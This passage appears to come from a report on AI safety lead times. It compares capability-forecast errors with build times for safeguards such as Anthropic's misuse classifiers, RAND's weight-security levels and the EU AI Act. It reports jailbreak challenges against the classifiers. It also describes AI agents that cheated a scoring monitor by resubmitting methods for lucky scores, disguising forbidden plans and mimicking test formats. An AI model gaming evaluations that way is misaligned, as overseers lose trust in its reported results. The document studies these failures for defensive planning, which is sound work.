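### The errors in months

To help set a lead time, an error in a forecast score has to be converted into months. Cybench scores rose from 35% to 82% over 2025. At a steady rate, they would have passed the forecast 62% about seven months into the year, five months early. This conversion is rough because real scores jump when a new model comes out. The same method gives the figures for OSWorld (a test of simple computer tasks), FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Negative errors mean models reached the level earlier than forecast.

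| Scored by | Kind of capability | Forecast | Outcome | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Dangerous (biology) | Match top virologists after 2030 | By April 2025 | −68 or more |
| Parry and colleagues | Dangerous (biology) | 27% of novices with AI succeed in the 2025 trial | 5.2% | Positive, size unknown |
| Epoch AI | Dangerous (hacking) | Cybench 62% at end of 2025 | 82% | About −5 |
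| Epoch AI | Dangerous (weapons) | 30% chance of OpenAI's "high" rating in 2025 | Happened | Cannot be computed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | General | 2.3% and 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | July 2025 | Cannot be computed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | General | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) 33% by end of 2030 | Around the start of 2026 | About −60 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | General | 80% task horizon of 3 hours at end of 2026 (public) | May 2026 | About −8 |
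| Epoch AI | General | OSWorld 60% at end of 2025 | 72.6% | About −3 |
| Epoch AI | General | FrontierMath 40% and RE-Bench 1.1 at end of 2025 | 40.7% and 1.13 | Less than −1 |
| AI Futures Project | General | SWE-bench Verified 85% by mid-2025 | 80.9% at end of 2025 | +6 or more |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial | OpenAI valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | About +4 |

An average of this column would mean little because the forecasts come from different groups, concern different abilities, and have horizons ranging from a few months to more than five years.

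The column also makes early arrivals look more common than they are. The two errors of about five years both come from forecasts for 2030 or later, and in 2026 such a forecast can only have been proven wrong by a capability arriving early. If a capability that experts expect in 2030 doesn't arrive until 2035, nobody will know the size of that error for years. Statisticians call this problem censoring. A developer can reduce it by scoring each forecast once its date has passed, whether or not the capability has arrived, rather than as soon as a model crosses the threshold. A capability that still hasn't arrived can be recorded as "at least this many months late".

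### Splitting the errors into bias and residual

Suppose the hypothetical developer has made six earlier forecasts and scored them all. The errors are invented.

| Past forecast | Error (months) | Difference from the average | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −14 | −10 | 100 |
| B | −10 | −6 | 36 |
| C | −5 | −1 | 1 |
| D | −3 | +1 | 1 |
| E | +2 | +6 | 36 |
| F | +6 | +10 | 100 |
| Average or total | −4 (average) | 0 (total) | 274 (total) |

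The bias is −4 months, so on average models crossed the thresholds four months earlier than forecast. The developer's forecasters now expect the next threshold in 28 months. Correcting for the bias shortens this to 24 months, the forecast arrival date used in the running example.

The scatter around the average remains. To measure it, the developer divides the total of the squared differences by five and takes the square root:

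√(274 / 5) = 7.4 months

It divides by five rather than six because it calculated the average from the same errors, which makes the differences slightly too small.

The average is itself uncertain, since six other forecasts would have given a different one. The standard deviation for the next forecast has to include that uncertainty:

7.4 × √(1 + 1/6) = 8.0 months

The residual error after correction is 8 months. Before correction, the six squared errors averaged about 62. Bias accounted for only 16 of that, or roughly a quarter, and scatter accounted for the rest.

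Six errors are also too few to estimate the bias or the standard deviation well. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a 90% confidence interval for the bias runs from about −10 to +2 months, so the developer cannot rule out that its forecasts are unbiased. The 90% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 5 to 15 months. Engineers' tolerance factors allow for this uncertainty from small samples. Real errors may also be lopsided, which would change the chance of a very early arrival.

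### Why the fit to past data is not a forecast error

A developer with no scored forecasts will usually underestimate its residual error if it fits a curve to past benchmark results and measures how far the results fall from the curve. The analyst picks a curve that passes close to results already seen, but a forecaster has to commit before seeing the result and can be wrong about the curve itself.

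In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. The government also gave this rate in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

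If a dangerous threshold is four doublings away, a model would cross it in 32 months at eight months per doubling, or in about 19 months at 4.7 months per doubling. The estimate fell by 13 months in a single season, and that was before the two models that beat both rates.

The fit alone gave little sign of such a large error. When AISI checked its February trend by leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range of less than four months over four doublings. This check shows whether the result depends on any single past model, but it cannot show whether the next model will follow the trend. AISI describes the curve as "not a future prediction", so later changes to it are revisions of a fit and should not be counted among the scored forecasts.

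Estimated doubling times also depend on the starting year. Lyptus Research found that AI hacking ability has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Over four doublings, that difference adds up to about 16 months. An analyst who picks the starting year after seeing which one fits best will understate the forecast error.

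Trends are still a good source of forecasts, as the 2022 tournament showed. The developer has to record the date that the trend implies and score it once the outcome is known. It can also fit the curve using only the data available in an earlier year and compare the prediction with what followed. This gives an estimate of the error sooner, but probably underestimates it if the developer already knows which kind of curve worked.

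A written record also makes clear what the forecast was. The AI Futures Project published a graph of coding task horizons that contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the same group's model. A developer should therefore record the exact median date, the definition of the threshold and the day of the forecast, and score that version even if it later finds a mistake in it.

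### Overlapping forecasts

Six forecasts provide six pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent, and errors often share a cause. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded AISI's hacking trend and doubled METR's longest 80% task horizon, so a developer with forecasts of both would have recorded two misses from one model. Adding forecasters does not solve this problem, because the 421 people who predicted the Cybench score were all predicting the same outcome.

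When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. With every prediction weighted equally, progress averaged 75% of the scenario's pace. The group preferred to average within each category first, partly so that computing power would not dominate, which lowered the figure to about 65%.

If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the number of independent forecasts that would measure the average equally well is:

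effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. With six forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent forecasts is 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7. A correlation that high is plausible if the forecasts cover the same two years and the same few models.

Shared causes also make the scatter look too small, because they push all the errors in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the scatter reflects only half of the true variance (the square of the standard deviation), so the measured 7.4 months would correspond to a true standard deviation of about 10.5 months.

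If the six earlier errors shared a cause, the effect on the developer depends on whether that cause still applies to the next forecast. If it does, for example because forecasters still underestimate the same new training method, the bias correction removes its effect and the residual error is still 8.0 months. If a new cause has replaced it, the correction no longer fits and the residual error is about 13 months. The running example uses 8 months, which assumes either that the six errors were independent or that their shared cause will last until the next threshold.

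## How long do different AI safeguards take to put in place?

Recorded times for putting AI safeguards in place range from a few days to more than five years. A developer can adjust a working misuse filter within days and deploy a new one in well under a year. Protecting a model against the most capable governments may take about five years. The European Union took slightly more than five years to go from proposing an AI law to being able to enforce its rules on the makers of general-purpose models.

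### Build times compared

Developers rarely publish when they began work on a safeguard, so most starting dates in the table mark when someone published a requirement, a method or a patch. The figures therefore only approximate the build time.

| Safeguard | Who builds it | Start | Finish | Months | What counts as ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix to a misuse classifier | Developer | Jailbreak found | Classifier adjusted | Often under 1 | The classifier blocks the jailbreak |
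| Misuse classifiers (Anthropic) | Developer | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 | Classifiers screen a public model for help with biological weapons |
| Vetted access (Anthropic) | Developer | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 | Staff check customers before exempting them from the classifiers |
| Monitoring of AI agents (one research project) | Developer | August 2025 | By August 2026 | 12 or less | A monitor finds cheating in completed runs |
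| Protection against theft by non-state groups (Anthropic) | Developer | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 | More than 100 new controls, some with exceptions |
| Protection against theft by the most capable states | Developer, suppliers and government | 2024 | Not finished | About 60 (estimate) | The system could plausibly stop most top-priority state operations |
| DNA synthesis screening (United States) | Society | October 2023 | April 2025 (planned) | 18 | Federally funded buyers use only suppliers that screen orders |
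| First COVID-19 vaccine from a large trial | Society | January 2020 | December 2020 | 11 | A regulator authorises it |
| Installing a software patch (LastPass case) | Society | Patch released | Not installed when attackers struck | More than 24 | The vulnerable computer runs the patched version |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Society | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | The Commission can enforce the rules |

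A developer controls the first five safeguards, because it can decide when to start, pay for the work and arrange the tests. For the sixth it needs hardware suppliers and probably a government, and it can only encourage the last four. The invented developer's forecast arrival date is 24 months away, and a law on the EU's timetable takes 63 months. If work on such a law began today, the lead time would be 24 − 63 = −39 months, so the developer could rely on the law only if legislators had started at least 39 months ago.

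### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It designed the third level, ASL-3, to stop people with basic technical training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop non-state groups from stealing the model. The company set out the standard in version 2.0 of its policy for handling dangerous models, which the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates to 15 October 2024. It activated the safeguards about seven months later, on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4.

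Anthropic could build on the safeguards of its earlier level, ASL-2. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), these included training models to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and a bounty for reporting universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on most questions in a field. They also included security measures against opportunistic thieves, such as supplier reviews and physical protection.

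The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users ask and what Claude answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how staff built them. They first wrote down which uses Anthropic prohibits, which are clearly acceptable, and which could be acceptable but touch on weapons. They then generated artificial requests and answers of each kind and trained the classifiers to block the harmful ones. The classifiers can stop an answer while Claude is producing it, and slower monitors look for jailbreaks afterwards.

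Seven months is one of three defensible build times for this work, depending on when the count starts. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model, and counting from that decision gives three months. But much of the research was complete by then, because Anthropic had run a programme in 2024 that paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. Counting from September 2023, when the first version of its policy outlined an ASL-3, gives 20 months. A developer that already has a tested prototype could plan on roughly three months, while one that still has to find a method should look at 20.

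The policy required safeguards that make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities, but it set no numerical threshold. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as placing significant obstacles in the most likely routes to harm. The report's largest body of evidence came from a public challenge in which people tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by earlier classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33.

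Those results are encouraging, but they came from a different system. The classifiers in service were smaller, and Anthropic aimed for fewer false alarms, so it acknowledged that they might be easier to defeat. It had also tested release candidates, and attackers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it reported having fixes. Several parts of the work remained unfinished on the day of activation:

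- The classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the capability threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.
- The limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model were still "preliminary".
- Some security controls had exceptions and bypasses that staff had yet to remove.
- Protection against more sophisticated insiders was still to come, and such insiders were outside the scope of the policy version that took effect eight days before activation.

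Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established whether the model needed it, because Anthropic could no longer show through testing that the model was far enough below the threshold. The safeguards therefore arrived with the first model that might have needed them. If the model had crossed the threshold, the lead time was about zero. For safeguards against theft it may have been negative, since the model could have been stolen before launch. Otherwise, the safeguards were early by an unknown amount.

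Early progress depended on research, because universal jailbreaks were easy to find when Anthropic made the commitment and nobody had a reliable defence. Later the work was mostly engineering and testing. Engineers had to reduce false alarms and limit the extra computation, and outside attackers each needed dozens of hours to produce a useful result. Staffing also mattered, as Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security and had 5.2% when it activated the safeguards.

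Once the classifiers are running, changes are much faster. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust them against a new jailbreak in 1 to 10 days, but that responding to an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months because it may require a new kind of defence. A developer should use the 1-to-10-day estimate only for maintaining a safeguard it already has.

### Restricted access and monitoring of agents

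Restricting a model to a few trusted users takes little new technology, but letting more people in takes longer. Anthropic exempts some customers with a legitimate need from its classifiers, but staff first check manually that the organisation is genuine, follows Anthropic's rules and keeps its own systems secure. How quickly access can expand depends on how many reviewers the developer hires and how quickly customers supply evidence, so checks that work for a hundred laboratories may be hard to extend to a hundred thousand.

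Developers also need safeguards against their own AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision. Public start and finish dates for company-wide monitoring are hard to find, but a research project gives an upper limit for one component. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a monitor to look for cheating in 1,601 attempts by AI agents to improve other models. The records were too long for a model to read at once, so they used a method for monitoring long runs that other researchers had published in August 2025. Chen and colleagues reported their results in August 2026, so going from the published method to a working monitor took a year or less.

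That monitor read the records only after each run, so it could not have stopped an agent from doing damage. Containment requires controls that act during the run. Chen and colleagues had one model check each agent's code before it could run, and used the operating system to keep the agents from accessing the hidden test data. These controls are easier to add to a new research project than to a company's existing systems. Before Anthropic could limit the flow of data out of its secure systems, it had to work out where data was already flowing. This kind of engineering is likely to be slow because employees rely on some connections for legitimate work.

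### RAND's security levels

Stealing a model means copying its weights, also called parameters. The thief can then run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
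|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few ways to reach the weights, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
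| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Nevo and colleagues list eight urgent measures, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights and keeping all copies in a few monitored systems. They consider most of these achievable within about a year if a company prioritizes them. They don't estimate how long each security level takes to build, but many of the eight measures belong to SL3, which defends against broadly the same kinds of attackers as ASL-3. Anthropic's seven months fits the one-year estimate, allowing for the exceptions that remained. The measures are mostly known practices, so progress depends on engineering, staff and employees' willingness to accept slower work.

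For defences against the most capable states, the same report suggests that development and installation might take five years, which would mean 2029 if work began in 2024. RAND offers this figure as an example, without a calculation. It also considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer cannot express that disagreement as a standard deviation in months, because the experts disagree about what "ready" would mean.

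Some preparatory work has since appeared. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers had finished or nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was still a first public draft in July 2026. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design for SL5 facilities, including devices that let data travel in only one direction. The detailed design is useful, but it came more than two years after the original report, and somebody still has to build and test the facility. It also covers only data centres that run finished models, while a thief could steal weights during training or research.

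The lead time for SL5 depends mainly on hardware and construction. A company can install new software on an existing server, but it cannot easily turn an ordinary data centre into an isolated one, and some of the specialised chips are not yet available as products. RAND expects developers to also need help from national security agencies. It recommends identifying the slow items early and starting them during work on lower levels. A developer that finished SL3 before ordering anything for SL5 would needlessly add one build time to the other.

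### Safeguards that society must build

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Some have done this voluntarily since 2009. In October 2023, a US presidential order called for a common screening framework. Officials published one six months later, in April 2024. From April 2025, researchers with federal funding were due to buy only from companies that followed it. Nine days after that requirement was due to start, another presidential order directed officials to revise or replace the framework.

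The plan thus allowed eighteen months for a rule based on existing screening methods. Most of that time went to agreeing on standards and letting many separate companies and buyers change their procedures. Readiness also depends on how widely the rule applies, because a customer turned away by one company can try another, perhaps in a country without the rule.

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine less than 11 months later, on 2 December. The vaccine arrived that quickly after decades of earlier research on the method behind it. Large trials took up much of the time between January and December, and manufacturing delayed most people's first dose well beyond the authorisation. A developer that counted on a vaccine as a safeguard would have to include those later months in its lead time.

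Developers may write a software patch in days, but users may take years to install it. According to RAND, the attack on the password manager LastPass began with a flaw on an employee's home computer that could have been patched more than two years earlier. Between 2015 and 2018, criminals used the SamSam ransomware to exploit flaws known since 2010–2012. RAND also cites scans that found known vulnerabilities or other security problems on about 40% of websites. These are cases where patching failed, so they do not give a typical delay, but they do show why a patch for software that runs hospitals or power stations has no single date by which it is in place. An AI model that finds flaws faster would help the people who write patches, but each owner would still have to test the update and find a time to install it.

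Legislation was the slowest completed safeguard in the table. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, after 39 months. Makers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Negotiation took up most of that time, and legislators deliberately left the last 24 months for companies and regulators to prepare. The original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them while the law was under way, as the technology changed.

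Narrower laws can take effect sooner. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and about 12 months later, in January 2026, it began requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. However, the legislature had debated a more demanding bill the year before, which the governor vetoed. SB 53 also requires less, because a duty to publish a framework does not itself put a classifier or a secure data centre in place.

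### Whether AI shortens the work

For the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic already used language models to generate training examples for its classifiers and Claude to help review routine code changes. In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, went further and let AI agents search for safety training methods.

The researchers chose ten well-known failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote a short paper. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger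 model or train on the test questions.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each test:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to the maximum. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. The mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, which discourages methods that fix only one symptom. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions.

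On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

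The comparison favours the agents because they could try a method, see the result and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. More relevant to build time, such a search can finish in two days for about $4 per agent-hour, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers were paid.

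A second experiment was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. It tested more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours, and the best reached 65% on an automated safety audit. The released model, after the full training, scored 72%. The 65% may overstate how safe the model had become, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, which the main study used as an independent check.

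The monitor and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan or imitated the format of a test. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 from the reported methods, but note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A developer using agents that tried harder would first need to build better monitoring, which also takes time.

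The study covers only failures that researchers can already measure with a quick test. Its jailbreak tests used three fixed kinds of attack, while the people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers had dozens of hours in which they could change tactics. The agents also didn't have to vet a customer, hire a security team or build a data centre. If finding a method took 3 of the hypothetical developer's 12 months of build time and AI cut that to a few days, the project would still take about nine months.

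Some failures may also appear only when a model works on a task for days, so each experiment on them would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If AI shortened the invented build time from 12 months to 9 but brought the arrival date forward from 24 months to 20, the longest possible lead time would fall from 12 months to 11.

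## How late do safeguard projects run?

Project teams usually finish later than they planned. NASA's science missions took 28% longer than scheduled, on average, to get from final design to launch, and students in a well-known experiment took 64% longer than they had predicted to finish their theses. AI safeguards with a published target date have a more mixed record: several were ready early or within days of the date, and the longest known delays came from decisions to postpone. A developer therefore has to correct its estimated build time for bias, as it does its forecast arrival date, and then allow for the variation that remains.

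### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is a person's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even though they know most similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it by telephoning 37 students close to finishing their honours theses. They asked each student for a best estimate of when they would submit, and for the dates if everything went as well or as poorly as it could.

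| Type of estimate | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

Half of the students missed even the pessimistic date. The averages leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger. A developer that asks its engineers for a worst-case date should not assume that the date includes a margin.

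In a second experiment, students were on average 74% sure that they would finish a piece of coursework by the date they gave, but only 37% did. The bias was just as large among students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions. In a third experiment, students thought aloud while predicting, and about 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about past projects and 3% were about things that might go wrong.

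The fourth experiment tested a remedy. Students predicted when they would complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Others did this and also described how they might finish the new assignment just as close to the deadline.

| Group | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Average size of the miss (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
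| No instructions about the past | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Connected past work to the new task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past did not by itself improve students' predictions. When students also connected it to the new task, they finished early as often as late, so their predictions were no longer biased, but they were still off by about two days. Capability forecasts also have error left over after the bias is removed.

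Deadlines also affected when students finished. Those with a two-week deadline finished after 9.1 days on average, and those with a one-week deadline finished the same work after 4.3. If a developer adds its margin to the engineers' schedule, the engineers may use it up. The developer would do better to have them aim for the earlier date and keep the margin out of their schedule.

Coursework is a poor guide to how far a large engineering project will overrun. Even within these experiments, the average overrun ranged from 18% to 84% when nobody prompted the students to use their past experience. There is better evidence that people tend to underestimate how long tasks will take. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently did so for power station overhauls, and *Backward planning* lists later studies that found the bias in personal, academic and work-related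 tasks.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects a project's planned duration using the record of similar projects. The planner divides each finished project's actual duration by its planned duration, then multiplies the new project's planned duration by each ratio to get a range of possible build times. The average of these times is an estimate corrected for bias, and their spread shows how much error remains. The planner doesn't need to know why the earlier projects ran late.

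Choosing the reference class is the difficult part, because every project looks unique to the people running it. The students in the experiments tended to blame their own late work on temporary or unusual causes. An AI developer might similarly leave a late security project out of the class because a supplier failed that year, though next year's project will probably have some other unexpected problem. Outsiders may be more willing to count such cases, but they have a bias toward late dates, which Buehler and colleagues found when they asked observers to predict when other people would finish.

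The ratios must also come from schedules, because a project can exceed its budget by a much larger factor than its schedule. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. It opened in 1973 and cost $102 million, almost 15 times as much as planned, but took less than three times as long.

The best-known figures on IT projects are also mainly about money. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six was an extreme case, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. A developer that used the 200% figure to estimate delays would triple its planned build time, but even these extreme projects took only about 1.7 times as long as planned.

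### NASA's joint confidence level

NASA requires its projects to plan for a stated probability of meeting both their cost and schedule targets, which NASA (2012) calls the joint confidence level. According to the National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017), NASA's administrator decided in March 2006 that projects should have budgets at the 70% confidence level, and by 2009 the rule covered cost and schedule jointly.

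Analysts attach a cost to each task in the project's schedule. Some costs, such as salaries, grow when a task takes longer, while others are fixed. The analysts then give each task a range of durations and costs, add specific risks and their probabilities, and simulate the project many times. If 70% of the simulated projects meet both their cost and schedule targets, the joint confidence level is 70%.

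A project is less likely to meet both its schedule and cost targets than to meet either one. If it had an 80% chance of meeting each and the two were unrelated, it would have a 64% chance of meeting both. Late projects usually cost more, so the true figure would be between 64% and 80%.

NASA gives the project team at least enough money for a 50% chance of finishing on time and within budget. Headquarters can hold the rest, up to the 70% level, and move it to another mission if the first one doesn't need it. This partly solves the problem of teams using up their margin.

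Researchers disagree about whether the policy has reduced overruns. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, compared 42 missions from before and after 2006. One of its analysts, Robert Bitten, told the National Academies that cost growth had fallen. Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018) found in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth* that schedule growth had fallen too, though Bitten was a co-author.

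Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, found no improvement from the policy. Prince, who managed a cost-estimating office at NASA, compared 13 missions that had a joint confidence level (JCL) with 25 that did not. Development ran 29.1% over schedule in the first group and 27.7% in the second, and no mission finished early. Neither this difference nor the one in cost was statistically significant. But the missions varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the policy's effect includes a reduction in schedule growth of as much as 18 percentage points.

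Much of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Prince measured growth from the project's own estimate at its preliminary design review. NASA's science directorate measured it from the agency's later commitment, which already included the reserve. For 13 missions in both sets of figures, costs grew by an average of 20.4% from the project's estimate and 4.5% from the agency's commitment. The policy therefore seems to have made NASA's promises more realistic without making its engineers' estimates more accurate. A lead time similarly allows for a late safeguard without speeding up the work.

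The promises may still have been too optimistic. Of the 13 missions with a joint confidence level, six or seven stayed within the committed cost, depending on which of Prince's figures one uses. At a 70% level, at least nine would be expected to. The shortfall could be due to chance, since there were so few missions. A developer that claims a 70% probability of finishing on time should check that claim against its own record in the same way.

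A few projects can also account for much of a portfolio's delays and cost overruns. SpaceNews reported that the average delay among NASA's major projects reached 13 months in 2018, the longest in a decade of audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), mainly because of the James Webb Space Telescope. That project's costs had begun to grow before the 70% rule existed. GAO's *Assessments of Major Projects* (2025) attributes almost half of all cost overruns since 2009 to three of 53 completed projects. GAO's *Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) reports that only two of 18 projects had new delays over the past year, totalling two months. But the portfolio's delays since the projects began add up to 14 years, or about nine months per project, so a single good year can make schedules look more reliable than they have been.

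### AI safeguards with published dates

AI safeguards have nothing like NASA's record, but the European Union and Anthropic have published some target dates and outcomes.

| Measure | Target | Outcome | Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | May 2025 | July 2025 | About 2 months | Slow work |
| EU technical standards | Before the high-risk duties began | Behind schedule in March 2026 | Unknown | Slow work |
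| EU duties for high-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months | Political choice after slow work |
| EU duties for high-risk products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months | Political choice after slow work |
| Report on data retention (Anthropic) | 1 April 2026 | 29 March 2026 | 3 days early | None |
| Choice of security research projects (Anthropic) | 1 April 2026 | By 2 April 2026 | 1 day at most | Slow work |
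| Policy proposals (Anthropic) | 1 July 2026 | By 8 July 2026 | 1 week at most | Slow work |
| Study of isolated networks (Anthropic) | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 4.5 months | Company priorities |
| Prototype for verifying model outputs (Anthropic) | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | None | None |
| Automated search for jailbreaks (Anthropic) | 1 January 2027 | 6 October 2026 | 3 months early | None |
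| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution (Anthropic) | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October 2026, partly met | Not applicable | Company priorities |

The delay to the Code of Practice seems to have come from slow drafting, because the duties it explains still began on schedule in August 2025. The delay left companies only about three weeks between the Code's publication and the start of those duties. When one organisation finishes late, the next may lose the time it needed to prepare.

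The EU used the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, to postpone the duties for high-risk AI, which apply in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices. The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft from March, justifies changing the Act partly on the grounds that technical standards for how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would oversee and assess compliance. The Commission also missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

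Slow work on the standards created the problem, but legislators made a political choice to move the deadlines. They could have kept the original dates and made companies comply without finished standards, at greater cost to those companies. They left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged. A developer that relies on a law as a safeguard has to allow for such decisions, which past drafting times will not predict.

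Anthropic (2026) publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its scaling policy has required since February 2026. The company says it will grade these public goals openly, and describes them in the policy as "not hard commitments". The results come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals that the company has met, changed or dropped.

Six of these goals have both a target date and a completion date. Counting from the day Anthropic set each goal, the median goal took almost exactly as long as planned, but the average took about 50% longer. The difference comes from the study of isolated networks, which was due after six weeks and took six months. Anthropic postponed it to put more people on a broader security programme, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast the work could have gone. The study still belongs in a reference class, because a safeguard is late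 whether the cause is technical or a staffing decision. Developers should also record the reason for a delay, since they can protect a project from staffing changes but not from technical surprises.

The good delivery dates also depend on what counts as finished. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" the isolated-network goal, but it did not focus on the physical security controls in the original plan. For the goal on Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, it tested its alignment arguments less than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of a sample of training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. A team that can reduce its scope will meet more deadlines than one that must reach a fixed standard, so these results probably understate how late a fully tested safeguard would be.

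The automated search for jailbreaks has the clearest test, a comparison with the participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty for its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system matched or beat the best human result in all 24 cases. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet this goal because the work needed new research, but it finished almost three months early. In May, Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Estimates of build times for research projects can therefore be too long as well as too short.

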